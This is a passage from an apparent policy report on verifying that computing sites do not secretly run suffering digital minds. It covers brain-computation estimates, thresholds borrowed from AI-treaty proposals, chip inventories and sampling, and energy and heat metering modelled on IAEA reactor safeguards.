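| Basis of estimate | Operations per second for one mind | Minds on the whole site | Minds on 1 per cent of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Carlsmith's main range | 10^13 | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Carlsmith's "more likely than not" figure | 10^15 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, central value | 10^16 | 10,000 | 100 |
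| High end of Carlsmith's main range | 10^17 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, each neuron's firing | 10^18 | 100 | 1 |
| Carlsmith's "unlikely to need more" figure | 10^21 | One, at a tenth of normal speed | One, at a thousandth |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, detailed electrical behaviour | 10^22 | One, at a hundredth of normal speed | One, at a ten-thousandth |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10^25 | One, at 1/100,000 of normal speed | One, at a ten-millionth |

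If the highest figures are right, the site is too small to hide human-like minds in any number. The low figures are a bigger concern for the verifier, and even they may be too high, because Carlsmith looked for amounts of computation that would be enough, and someone might find a way to manage with much less. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough, though a better design might use fewer. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told him that the brain probably performs at least some tasks about as efficiently as possible. If so, the minimum for a mind with all human abilities may not be far below the brain-based estimates, but minds with fewer abilities might still need much less.

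### Smaller minds and the computation needed for suffering

A mind could be much smaller than a human one, as animal brains show. Sandberg and Bostrom report that a macaque has 14 per cent as many synapses as a human, a cat 3 per cent, a rat 0.26 per cent and a mouse 0.1 per cent. If computation scales with synapses and a human needs 10^15 operations per second, one accelerator could run about 7 macaque-like minds, 33 cat-like minds or 1,000 mouse-like minds. One per cent of the example site could run a million mouse-like minds. If computation scales with neurons instead, one accelerator could run about 100,000 bee-like minds, because a honey bee has 950,000 neurons, about a hundred-thousandth of the human number.

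A designer could also build a mind with very few abilities. Carlsmith's estimates cover everything a human brain can do, including recognising faces and reviewing scientific papers, but a mind could presumably suffer without being able to do either. Its surroundings could be simple too. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing world for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, a large fraction of one accelerator's capacity. They think a much cruder world would be enough to keep a simulated human functioning, but that the person would probably find it confining. The simulations that need the least computation might therefore be among the worst to live in.

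Nobody knows how much computation suffering needs. Carlsmith defines his target as producing the right outputs for given inputs, and explicitly leaves out consciousness and whether a system matters morally. A system might therefore pass all his tests without feeling anything, and pain might be possible in a much simpler one. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* notes that theories of welfare can conflict even about a system whose workings are fully known. For example, philosophers dispute whether frustrating a digital mind's strong desires would harm it if it had few or no conscious experiences.

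Estimates of the brain's computation can supply a unit of account, but not a safe minimum. A community that cares about mouse-like minds as well as human-like ones would need a threshold about a thousand times lower. Including bee-like minds would lower it by another factor of 100, enough for an ordinary laptop to matter.

### Setting a significant quantity

Thresholds in AI treaty proposals depend heavily on the harm they are meant to prevent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training an AI system with more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for training with more than 10^22. The treaty would also ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) together outside a monitored site.

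Other proposals are more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set thresholds. The highest threshold for a ban on training is 10^27 operations. Some proposals also limit how fast a computer may run, requiring a license from 10^17 or 10^18 operations per second and banning speeds above 10^19 or 10^20.

| AI threshold | Equivalent in human-like minds at 10^15 operations per second |
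|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | 16 minds running continuously |
| 10^17 operations per second, lowest licensing threshold | 100 minds running continuously |
| 10^20 operations per second, highest ban | 100,000 minds running continuously, or the whole example site |
| 10^22 operations, lowest monitoring threshold | One mind for about four months |
| 10^24 operations, strictest ban | 32 mind-years |
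| 10^27 operations, most permissive bans | 32,000 mind-years |

The AI thresholds can be fairly high because training a leading system takes thousands of chips, and a much smaller training run generally produces a weaker system. Scher and colleagues still chose low figures, since nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that such thresholds must fall over time, because better algorithms produce the same capabilities with less computation. A threshold for minds would also have to fall if programmers found ways to run them with less computation.

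There is also no minimum amount of computation below which hidden minds are harmless. A thief with a tenth of the plutonium for a bomb cannot make a tenth of an explosion. But a tenth of a mind-year could be five weeks of torment. The smallest amount that matters to the mind may be minutes. A significant quantity for minds is therefore a decision about how much hidden suffering the inspection system may fail to notice, expressed in operations:

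significant quantity = mind-years the system must detect × operations per mind-year

If the communities choose 1,000 mind-years, the significant quantity is 3.2 × 10^25 operations, or 1 per cent of what the example site could perform in a year. They should fix it as an absolute number, as the IAEA does, because 1 per cent of the yearly capacity of a site ten times larger would be 10,000 mind-years. They should also keep it separate from the smallest amount the instruments can detect. If the meters can detect nothing smaller than 5,000 mind-years, the communities can see that the system falls short by a factor of five.

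The smallest amount that matters also depends on the brain estimate. If a human-like mind needs only 10^13 operations per second, the same 3.2 × 10^25 operations would cover 100,000 mind-years. To keep the limit at 1,000 mind-years, the verifier would have to detect amounts as small as 0.01 per cent of the site's computation.

### Slow minds, fast minds and the accounting period

Running a mind more slowly reduces the power it needs at any moment but not the total computation. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a simulation's demands fall in proportion to its speed. At a hundredth of normal speed, a human-like mind would need 10^13 operations per second, a hundredth of an accelerator's capacity, but it would take a century to live through one year and would still use one mind-year of computation.

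A verifier who looks only for large jumps in activity could miss many slow minds, so it also has to add up small discrepancies over long periods. Suppose the verifier can reliably detect 1,000 mind-years of hidden computation in an annual balance, and the community hides 400 every year. If the alarm is set to allow 5 per cent false alarms, each annual balance has about a 37 per cent chance of triggering it. After ten years the community has hidden 4,000 mind-years. If the measurement errors are random from year to year, the smallest total the verifier can reliably detect over the decade is about 3,200, so a ten-year balance would probably expose the community. If the errors come from one badly calibrated meter, the smallest detectable total rises to 10,000, and the hidden minds could easily go unnoticed.

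Detecting fast minds requires short accounting periods. A mind running at a thousand times normal speed would occupy 1,000 accelerators, 1 per cent of the site, and live through a year in under nine hours. This is one mind-year out of 100,000 in an annual balance, far too little to notice, but 1 per cent of a balance covering only those nine hours. The verifier must therefore take frequent readings to catch short bursts, and keep them for years to catch computation that adds up slowly.

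A cap on hidden computation limits how much a hidden mind can experience before inspectors find it better than a deadline alone does, because a mind running a thousand times faster than normal experiences 83 years in a month. If running faster takes proportionally more hardware, 1,000 accelerators can produce at most 83 mind-years in a month, whether they run 1,000 minds at normal speed or one mind a thousand times faster. Detecting them within a day would reduce this to less than three mind-years.

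## Declaring and checking the stock of processors

So far the verifier has only the community's word that the example site holds 100,000 accelerators. If it holds 101,000, every ceiling the verifier calculates will be too low. The verifier therefore starts with an inventory. The community lists its processors, and inspectors compare the list first with the machines and then with records of what factories have made and sold.

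### What the community declares

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, governments would have 120 days to register every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, and would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. Each entry would give the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the network links between them. To calculate an operations ceiling, a verifier would also need each chip type's peak rate and memory.

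A processor's peak rate varies with numerical precision, so the communities must agree on a format. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, uses the rate for 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, the database uses its 16-bit rate. A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but has no 8-bit mode would therefore count as one H100-equivalent under Scher and colleagues' definition and about half of one in the database.

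Memory and network links matter because peak rate is only a rough guide to useful work. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The draft treaty also covers slower chips if together they have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. It treats chips in different places as one cluster if the links between them are fast enough or they work on the same task.

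### Tags, seals and changes to the stock

A serial number on a casing identifies only the casing. A tag that breaks when someone removes it from the circuit board is better. A secret key stored inside the chip is better still, because the verifier can send the chip a random number and check that the reply carries the right digital signature. The verifier could test all 100,000 accelerators this way in minutes, though the results would be reliable only if nobody had copied the keys. Scher and colleagues doubt that the security of current chips would withstand a determined government, so inspectors would still have to look at the hardware.

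Inspectors could seal each rack after counting its processors. They would then have to recount only the racks whose seals had been broken, as with sealed plutonium tanks. If each server holds eight accelerators and each rack holds four servers, the example site has 3,125 racks. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities worldwide, about as many as seven such sites would need with one seal per rack.

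Under the draft treaty, an owner who wanted to move chips would give at least 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken and surplus chips would be counted as working until the treaty's technical body certified their destruction. Otherwise an owner could write off a chip, repair it and use it elsewhere. Salvaging parts would also require permission. By the same reasoning, a chip sent away for repair should probably keep its entry, with the workshop listed as its location, and any replacement should get a new entry.

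These records give the number of processors that should be present:

expected stock = opening stock + arrivals − departures − certified destructions

If the site starts with 100,000 accelerators, receives 6,000, sends away 2,500 and destroys 500, it should have 103,000. If inspectors find 102,990, either someone made a clerical mistake or ten accelerators are somewhere else.

### Counting a sample

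For a physical count, inspectors first halt all movements, including those between the community's sites, so that no machine appears in two counts. They then draw entries at random from the list, go to the stated positions, read the tags and test the chips. An entry is false if the chip is missing, is a dummy or differs from its description. If a fraction p of the entries is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one is:

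probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 listed accelerators are really running in another building. Each check then has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a true entry, and the chance that 299 checks all do so is 0.99^299, or just under 5 per cent. So 299 checks are enough for a 95 per cent chance of discovery. The number rises quickly as the false entries become rarer:

| False entries among 100,000 | Checks for a 50 per cent chance | Checks for a 95 per cent chance |
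|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 69 | 299 |
| 100 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 10 | 6,932 | 29,956 |

The formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed for large samples, because it allows inspectors to draw the same entry twice. If they never repeat an entry, they need about 25,900 checks to find at least one of ten false entries, which is still more than a quarter of the site. Ten accelerators could matter, because at the low end of Carlsmith's range they could run 1,000 human-like minds.

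Inspectors also have to draw the entries independently. If false entries fill whole servers, opening 38 servers and testing every accelerator inside amounts to only 38 checks, not 299, and the chance of discovery falls from 95 per cent to 32 per cent. If a test detects a false entry only half the time, inspectors need about 600 independent checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

As with undeclared workloads, sampling from the list cannot reveal an accelerator that was never on it. Inspectors can partly make up for this by starting from the hardware, as warehouse auditors do with stock. They choose rack positions at random, or search whole rooms, and check whether the machines they find are on the list. This can expose unlisted machines only in places inspectors can enter. For machines elsewhere, they can look for a gap between what the community acquired and what it declared, or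 search for the site.

### Comparing holdings with production

Reconciliation applies the same bookkeeping to the whole community:

unaccounted for = chips made + imports − exports − certified scrap − declared holdings

For example, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, while NVIDIA catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. An investigator could ask about the remaining 50,000 or so, which is half as many accelerators as the example site has. The gap does not prove that anyone smuggled them, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

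Records of the world's accelerators are less complete. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million accelerators, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, ten times as many as the example site has.

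Epoch AI gives these figures in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. The difference is large for newer models. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the accelerators it makes for Google, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

Epoch AI has also revised its totals. Its *Changelog* (2026) records that on 15 April it fixed an error that had inflated both the untraced remainder and the total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, and that on 30 April it added estimates of NVIDIA chips smuggled into China. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say which version they used. Their figure for China is 5.5 per cent of the total, close to the "just over 5%" that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gave before smuggled chips were included, so they may have used a version from before 30 April. If their figures also predate the 15 April correction, the corrected total would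 be about 19.2 million and the traced share 82 per cent.

Smuggling alone could account for much of the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a central figure of 660,000. It averaged two methods. The first assumes that publicly alleged cases represent roughly a quarter of the total, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales, which gives about 700,000. The rough agreement is encouraging, but both methods rely on guesses about unobserved trade.

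Epoch AI also "traced" chips only by estimating who bought them, not by following individual chips to a building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that NVIDIA discloses roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, and that Epoch AI divides this share among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing only 15 per cent of the total, although it was looking only for large ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the source of the production figures, covers five chip designers and does not subtract retired chips. Most of its ranges for individual models and quarters span a factor of about two.

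A verifier with access to manufacturers' serial numbers could do much better, and the small number of large owners would help. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Those figures are already old, and by October 2026 the capacity sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. At that rate, the number of untraced machines would grow quickly even if their share of the total stayed constant.

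### Consolidating the stock and watching factories

Scher and colleagues propose bringing existing chips under control starting with the largest clusters. On the first day, inspectors would go to sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, most of which could keep running where they are. Sites with more than 1,000 would follow by day 10 and those with more than 100 by day 100. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move them into secured facilities, but would still own them and could use them remotely.

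The plan allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 H100s, although the treaty sets a deadline of 120 days for registering every cluster above 16. The longer period seems more realistic. Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than 100 H100s may be quite difficult to find, and say they chose 16 partly because lower thresholds become increasingly infeasible. A verifier looking for a few dozen minds would be working at or below that limit.

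For new chips, the treaty would place inspectors at the factories. They would track each accelerator from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared cluster. They would also monitor the makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside the processor. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop producing AI chips. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent by letting inspectors weigh, and in some cases X-ray, large vehicles leaving former missile plants.

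Tracking new chips is feasible today because so few companies can make the parts. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on these processors. Koopmanschap and Barten count three producers of high-bandwidth memory. They conclude that tracking new chips should remain workable even if the threshold for concern falls, but that finding chips that are already hidden becomes much harder.

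### Checking where a chip is

The same secret key that identifies a chip can help to locate it. A server at a known place sends a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 300 kilometres away. Developers have demonstrated this kind of check on H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation think tank.

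American lawmakers want location checks on exported AI chips to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify whether the chips have gone to forbidden destinations. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

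The Chip Security Act was close to a vote in early December 2026. In July, lawmakers expected to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Jim Banks's office. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills, Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). If the Chip Security Act is one of them and keeps its March wording, the government will have a year to impose the requirement.

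The Chip Security Act might not require timed signals. The March text also allows periodic inventories at the buyer's site, and the Commerce Department would choose among the options. Rehman objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" visits need not be unannounced, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. This objection matters just as much for a welfare floor.

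Timed signals would help a community's verifier less than they would help an export authority. They could show that an accelerator had not left the region but could hardly distinguish the declared site from a hidden building in the same town. Chips that are switched off or disconnected do not reply, so inspectors would have to treat each silent chip as missing until they had seen it. Older chips would need new firmware, and Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to install it.

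### Gaming cards and ordinary processors

Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards and general-purpose processors from their analysis, and Epoch AI tracks only dedicated accelerators. The draft treaty counts the total capacity of any chips that could run AI, so it does not need a precise definition of an AI chip, but it still exempts small collections. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

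This exemption leaves a much larger gap in detecting undeclared minds than in verifying AI treaties. By Baker and colleagues' figures, a high-end gaming card has about a third of an H100's capacity. If a community's households own 300,000 such cards, their combined capacity equals that of the example site. About 3,000 of them running continuously for a year could produce 1,000 mind-years, the example threshold for a significant quantity. Scattered cards are of little use for training a leading AI system, which needs fast connections between chips, but a single card could run hundreds of mouse-like minds without a network.

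A community could narrow the gap without searching homes. Sales and import records would give the total number of cards, and the verifier could report their capacity separately as uninspected. Sellers could also report bulk purchases. The treaty similarly calls for governments to make reasonable efforts to notice when someone is assembling a large cluster from loose chips. Ordinary processors inside a declared data centre are easier to account for because the verifier can list them and add up their peak rates. If each performed a hundredth as many operations as an H100, 100,000 of them would add 1,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 per cent of the accelerators' capacity.

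### Processors faster than declared

An inventory can list the right number of processors and still understate their computing capacity. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100. If the example site declared 1,000 accelerators that fast as H100s, it would have about 1,300 H100-equivalents of undeclared capacity.

An operations ceiling depends on the fastest a chip could ever work, but a speed test may understate this because the owner's software may be holding the chip back. The verifier can get closer to the maximum by comparing the chip with a sample bought directly from the manufacturer. For an unfamiliar design, engineers could open some chips, count the arithmetic units under a microscope and multiply by the highest clock speed the circuits could sustain. This destroys the chips, but under the sampling formula they would need to open only 299, or 0.3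 per cent of the site's chips, for a 95 per cent chance of including one of the 1,000 faster ones.

### Communities that make their own processors

Reconciliation requires someone outside the community to know how many chips it received. If the community makes its own chips, the production figure comes from the party under inspection. China is already moving toward making its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Huawei overtook NVIDIA as the country's leading source of AI computing capacity, at least on paper specifications.

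The verifier would then have to check the factory's production as well as its finished processors. A standard 300-millimetre silicon wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100's. Suppose a plant processes 1,000 wafers a month and reports that half the processors, or 30,000, work. If 55 per cent actually work, the plant has 3,000 undeclared processors a month, or 36,000 a year, which is more than a third of the example site's stock. The verifier therefore cannot rely on the reported success rate. Inspectors would have to account for all 60,000 positions on the wafers each month, either as a numbered processor on the register or as scrap destroyed under supervision.

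Production machinery would need its own register. Inspectors could seal the lithography machines' counters and compare the number of wafers exposed with the number the plant declared. Scher and colleagues would restrict sales of this machinery more tightly than sales of chips, because AI chips typically last a few years while a factory can produce them for many. Chip transfers between treaty members would normally go ahead, but machinery transfers would need the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council.

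Component purchases provide another check on the declared stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how much advanced circuitry, memory and packaging the leading chip designers use. If each accelerator needs five stacks of memory and a community has bought 550,000 stacks, it could have built 110,000 accelerators, even if it declares only 100,000. This check doesn't work if the community also makes its own memory.

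Secret chip factories are a smaller worry for now, because Koopmanschap and Barten think that plants making leading AI chips are too large and complex for anyone to build covertly at present. They expect this to change if less capable chips become enough for a violation, although the plants would still be easier to find than the computing sites they supplied. Less capable chips may already be enough for hidden minds. A community could use older machinery to make slower processors and run more of them, but it would usually need more electricity for the same number of operations.

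## Measuring energy in and heat out

A count of processors doesn't show how hard they ran, so the verifier also needs a record of energy use. Energy can't appear or vanish inside the accounting boundary, so over any period:

electricity in + fuel energy in + on-site generation = heat out + energy exported + increase in stored energy

On-site generation means sources that burn no fuel, such as solar panels. The verifier leaves out a diesel generator's output because the sum already includes the generator's fuel. Exported energy is mostly electricity sold back to the grid. Stored energy is the energy in batteries and in tanks of cold or warm water.

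Suppose the example site draws 120 megawatts from the grid, with 100 for the accelerators and their servers and 20 for cooling and everything else. That is 2,880 megawatt-hours a day. If the site also burns fuel containing 10 megawatt-hours while testing a generator, and its batteries gain 5, then 2,885 megawatt-hours should leave as heat. If the verifier measures 3,000 instead, either an instrument is wrong or 115 megawatt-hours came from an unrecorded supply. That would be enough to run about 4,800 accelerators all day.

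### Why the electricity becomes heat

When a transistor switches, current flows through materials with electrical resistance and heats them. Fans and pumps move air and water, and friction turns that motion into heat too. The results of the computation leave the building as data, which carry hardly any energy. If a million optical fibres each carried a milliwatt of light out of the site, the total would be 1 kilowatt, or a hundred-thousandth of the power the accelerators draw.

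The verifier can therefore measure the same energy a second time, as heat, using thermometers and flow meters instead of electrical instruments. A community that secretly brought in extra power would also have to get rid of the extra heat without the verifier noticing.

### Meters at the grid, the rack and the chip

The verifier can measure electricity where it enters the site, where it enters each rack, or inside each chip. The costs below are rough.

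| Place | What the reading includes | Typical accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Everything on the site, including cooling, lights and conversion losses | 0.2 per cent for a good meter, plus the errors of its transformers | $100,000 or more per connection |
| Rack | The servers and switches in one rack, with their fans and power supplies | About 1 per cent | $1,000 to $3,000 per metered power strip |
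| Chip | The accelerator, but not the rest of the server | Often quoted as about 5 per cent | No extra hardware |

Grid meters are a mature technology because electricity companies use them to bill large customers. A meter's accuracy class is the largest error that the standard permits over most of its normal range, so a class 0.2 meter must stay within 0.2 per cent. At high voltage the meter also needs transformers to scale down the current and the voltage, and each adds an error. If each of the three errors is equally likely to fall anywhere within ±0.2 per cent, their combined standard deviation is also about 0.2 per cent. By the 3.3σ rule, the smallest discrepancy the verifier could reliably detect at a 120-megawatt site would be about 0.8 megawatts, or 800 accelerators, even if every other figure in the balance were exact.

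The grid reading also includes equipment that does no computing. Of the 20 megawatts of overhead at the example site, cooling might take 10, losses in transformers and backup power supplies 5, networking and storage 4, and lights and offices 1. The verifier can meter the cooling plant and the network directly, and find the losses by comparing readings on either side of the transformers and power supplies. It shouldn't rely on an annual average from the community. If cooling takes 10 megawatts on average but only 6 on a winter day, a verifier who subtracts 10 that day will underestimate the computing load by 4 megawatts, enough for 4,000 accelerators. Where the verifier can't measure an overhead load, it should subtract the smallest plausible figure.

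Rack meters avoid most of this subtraction. With 3,125 racks drawing 32 kilowatts each, a 1 per cent error in one rack is 320 watts, about a third of what an accelerator and its share of the server draw. Independent errors would nearly cancel across the site, leaving an error of about 0.02 per cent of the total, but a shared calibration error of 1 per cent would amount to a full megawatt. The verifier can detect a shared error, or a circuit that bypasses the rack meters, by subtracting the overhead from the grid reading and comparing the result with the sum of the racks. Two power strips per rack at $1,500 each would cost about $9 million, compared with about $3 billion for the site's accelerators at the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s.

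The chips' own sensors are the cheapest option but the hardest to rely on. NVIDIA builds them into its server accelerators and consumer graphics cards. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), a paper on an external measuring device, software could typically read only averaged values until a driver update in May 2023, and new readings still appear only about ten times a second. Researchers studying short programs have had to make them run several orders of magnitude longer to collect enough readings. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) tested the sensors of more than 70 NVIDIA processors, checked their accuracy against an external meter, and proposed a standard procedure for using them.

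Slow readings would barely affect a monthly total if each one covered the whole interval since the previous one. But if a sensor sampled only a quarter of each interval, a workload whose power rose and fell in step with the sampling could make the total badly wrong. The readings also pass through software that the community controls. A verifier could use them to locate an anomaly that an external meter had already detected, but shouldn't base the balance on them.

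Accurate commercial meters are a good start, but external meters also need protection so that both sides can trust that nobody has altered them. Baker and colleagues think power meters could be retrofitted to existing AI data centres, but they say someone still has to design or identify suitable sensors and build tamper-proof enclosures for the servers.

### Measuring heat from coolant

Most large AI sites use water or a similar liquid to carry heat away. The verifier measures how much liquid flows and how much it warms up:

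heat per second = mass of water per second × heat capacity × temperature rise

Warming a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4,190 joules. If the water warms by 10 degrees passing through the example site, removing 100 megawatts of heat takes about 2,400 kilograms of water a second. Fishman (2024) describes the same calculation as a way to estimate the power of the McMaster Nuclear Reactor, a 5-megawatt research reactor in Canada.

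Small temperature errors can cause significant errors in the calculated heat. If the measured rise is wrong by 0.1 kelvins out of 10, the calculated heat is wrong by 1 per cent, or 1 megawatt. The same 0.1-kelvin error would change the result by only 0.5 per cent if the site used half as much water and let it warm by 20 kelvins. At a fifth of full load, with the pumps still running at full speed, the water would warm by only 2 kelvins and the error in the heat would grow to 5 per cent.

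Flow is easier to measure accurately. An ultrasonic meter clamps to the outside of a pipe, so nobody has to cut into it, and times sound pulses travelling with and against the current. *Feedwater flow measurement and experience using clamp-on transit-time ultrasonic flow meter* reports an uncertainty of about 0.63 per cent at nuclear power plants. Combined with a 1 per cent temperature error, that gives an uncertainty of about 1.2 per cent in the heat measurement. If these figures are standard deviations, the verifier could reliably detect discrepancies only of about 4 megawatts or more, which is four times what 1,000 hidden human-like minds would draw at 10^15 operations per second each.

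Reactor operators have long experience with such measurements, which can be quite accurate. Hassan, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Thermal Power in the 3 MW TRIGA MARK II*, measured 98 kilowatts when a research reactor was running at 100 kilowatts. But the measurements can also be consistently wrong, and *Managing Systematic Errors in the NBSR Thermal Power Determination* (2017) describes upgrades that fixed this problem at an American research reactor. The upgraded temperature sensors have an expected uncertainty of about 0.2 degrees Fahrenheit, or 0.11 kelvins, close to the figure in the example.

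Instruments can also drift. Most nuclear power plants measure water flow with a narrowed section of pipe called a venturi, and Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, notes that chemical deposits can make the reading inaccurate. A verifier could check for such faults by switching on an electric heater of known power inside the boundary. If a 5-megawatt heater raises the electricity reading by 5 megawatts and the heat reading by only 4.8, the heat measurement is about 4 per cent low. Swapping the inlet and outlet thermometers also helps, because a constant difference between them raises the heat reading in one arrangement and lowers it in the other. Inspectors should also sample the coolant, since antifreeze lowers its heat capacity.

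Some of the heat may leave in air. If water carries 85 megawatts and air carries 15, a 10 per cent error in the air measurement is 1.5 megawatts. Such errors are easy to make, because air moves unevenly through large ducts and leaks out through doors. Cooling a 100-megawatt site with air alone would take about 8,000 cubic metres of air a second if the air warmed by 10 kelvins. A verifier would measure heat more accurately at sites where liquid cools nearly everything.

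### Batteries, heat stores and other supplies

Stored energy can distort the energy balance over a short period but has little effect over a long one. Backup batteries that could run the accelerators for five minutes hold about 8 megawatt-hours, which is 8 per cent of what the accelerators use in an hour but only 0.001 per cent of what they use in a year. A battery charged inside the boundary adds nothing to the total, because the electricity has already passed through the meter.

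A tank of cold water can delay heat in the same way. Warming 10,000 tonnes of water by 10 kelvins absorbs about 116 megawatt-hours, which is all the accelerators' heat for about 70 minutes, or an unexplained megawatt for almost five days. Someone would then have to cool the water again, which would send the heat through the cooling system. If the verifier records the tank's temperature and the batteries' charge at the start and end of each period, it can include both in the balance.

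Stored energy delivered to the site is a bigger concern, and fuel holds far more energy than batteries of the same volume. Running 1,000 accelerators for a year takes 8,760 megawatt-hours. A battery the size of a shipping container holds about 5 megawatt-hours, so supplying that much would take nearly five deliveries a day. A tanker carrying 30,000 litres of diesel could supply about 120 megawatt-hours through a generator, so 73 deliveries a year would be enough. Many data centres already have diesel generators for power cuts. Inspectors would therefore need to measure the fuel in the tanks, seal the counters that record each generator's running hours, check deliveries at the gate, and put a separate meter on any gas pipeline.

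Some sites sell their waste heat, for example by piping warm water to nearby homes. The verifier must meter that pipe as carefully as the main cooling loop. If it missed 5 megawatts of exported heat, the site could bring in 5 megawatts of unmetered electricity and the balance would still look correct, because the two omissions would cancel.

Inspectors would have to trace every cable, pipe and duct that crosses the boundary and compare them with the building's plans. They would repeat the check after any construction work. During planned maintenance, they could also disconnect the metered supply, with the batteries and generators locked off. Any machine that kept running would have another source of power.

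### Heat monitors at nuclear reactors

Nuclear inspectors already use heat as evidence of undeclared activity. A research reactor can make plutonium if someone places uranium in or near its core, and higher power generally allows it to make more. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes the advanced thermohydraulic power monitor, which measures the temperature and flow of water in the reactor's main cooling loop. It uses these measurements to calculate the reactor's power and the total energy produced. Inspectors compare the result with what the operator declared and judge whether the reactor could have made a substantial amount of plutonium.

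The monitor doesn't depend on radiation from the reactor core, which changes whenever the operator rearranges the fuel. A heat meter at a computing site would have the same advantage, since it works regardless of which program is running. The IAEA houses the electronics of its unattended monitors in tamper-evident cabinets with backup power for short outages, and tests each system for at least 90 days before installing it.

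The IAEA generally reserves these monitors for reactors that produce more than 25 megawatts of heat. Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm's *Safeguards at research reactors* (1996) attributes the threshold to studies which found that a smaller reactor could not make 8 kg of plutonium, one significant quantity, in a year. Similarly, by a common rule of thumb, a reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, or about 8.2 kg in a year at 25 megawatts.

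Reid, Anzelon and Budlong-Sylvester (2016), in *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors*, argue that inspectors should not rely on a reactor's official power rating, because many reactors have large safety margins and could run above their rating, or for more hours than the operator declares. Monitoring power over time lets inspectors put an upper bound on plutonium production. Reid and colleagues also recommend checking how much heat the pumps and heat exchangers could remove, since higher power needs more cooling. At a computing site, cooling equipment much larger than the declared machines need would be a reason to look for undeclared ones, though an honest operator might have installed the extra capacity as a backup or for future growth.

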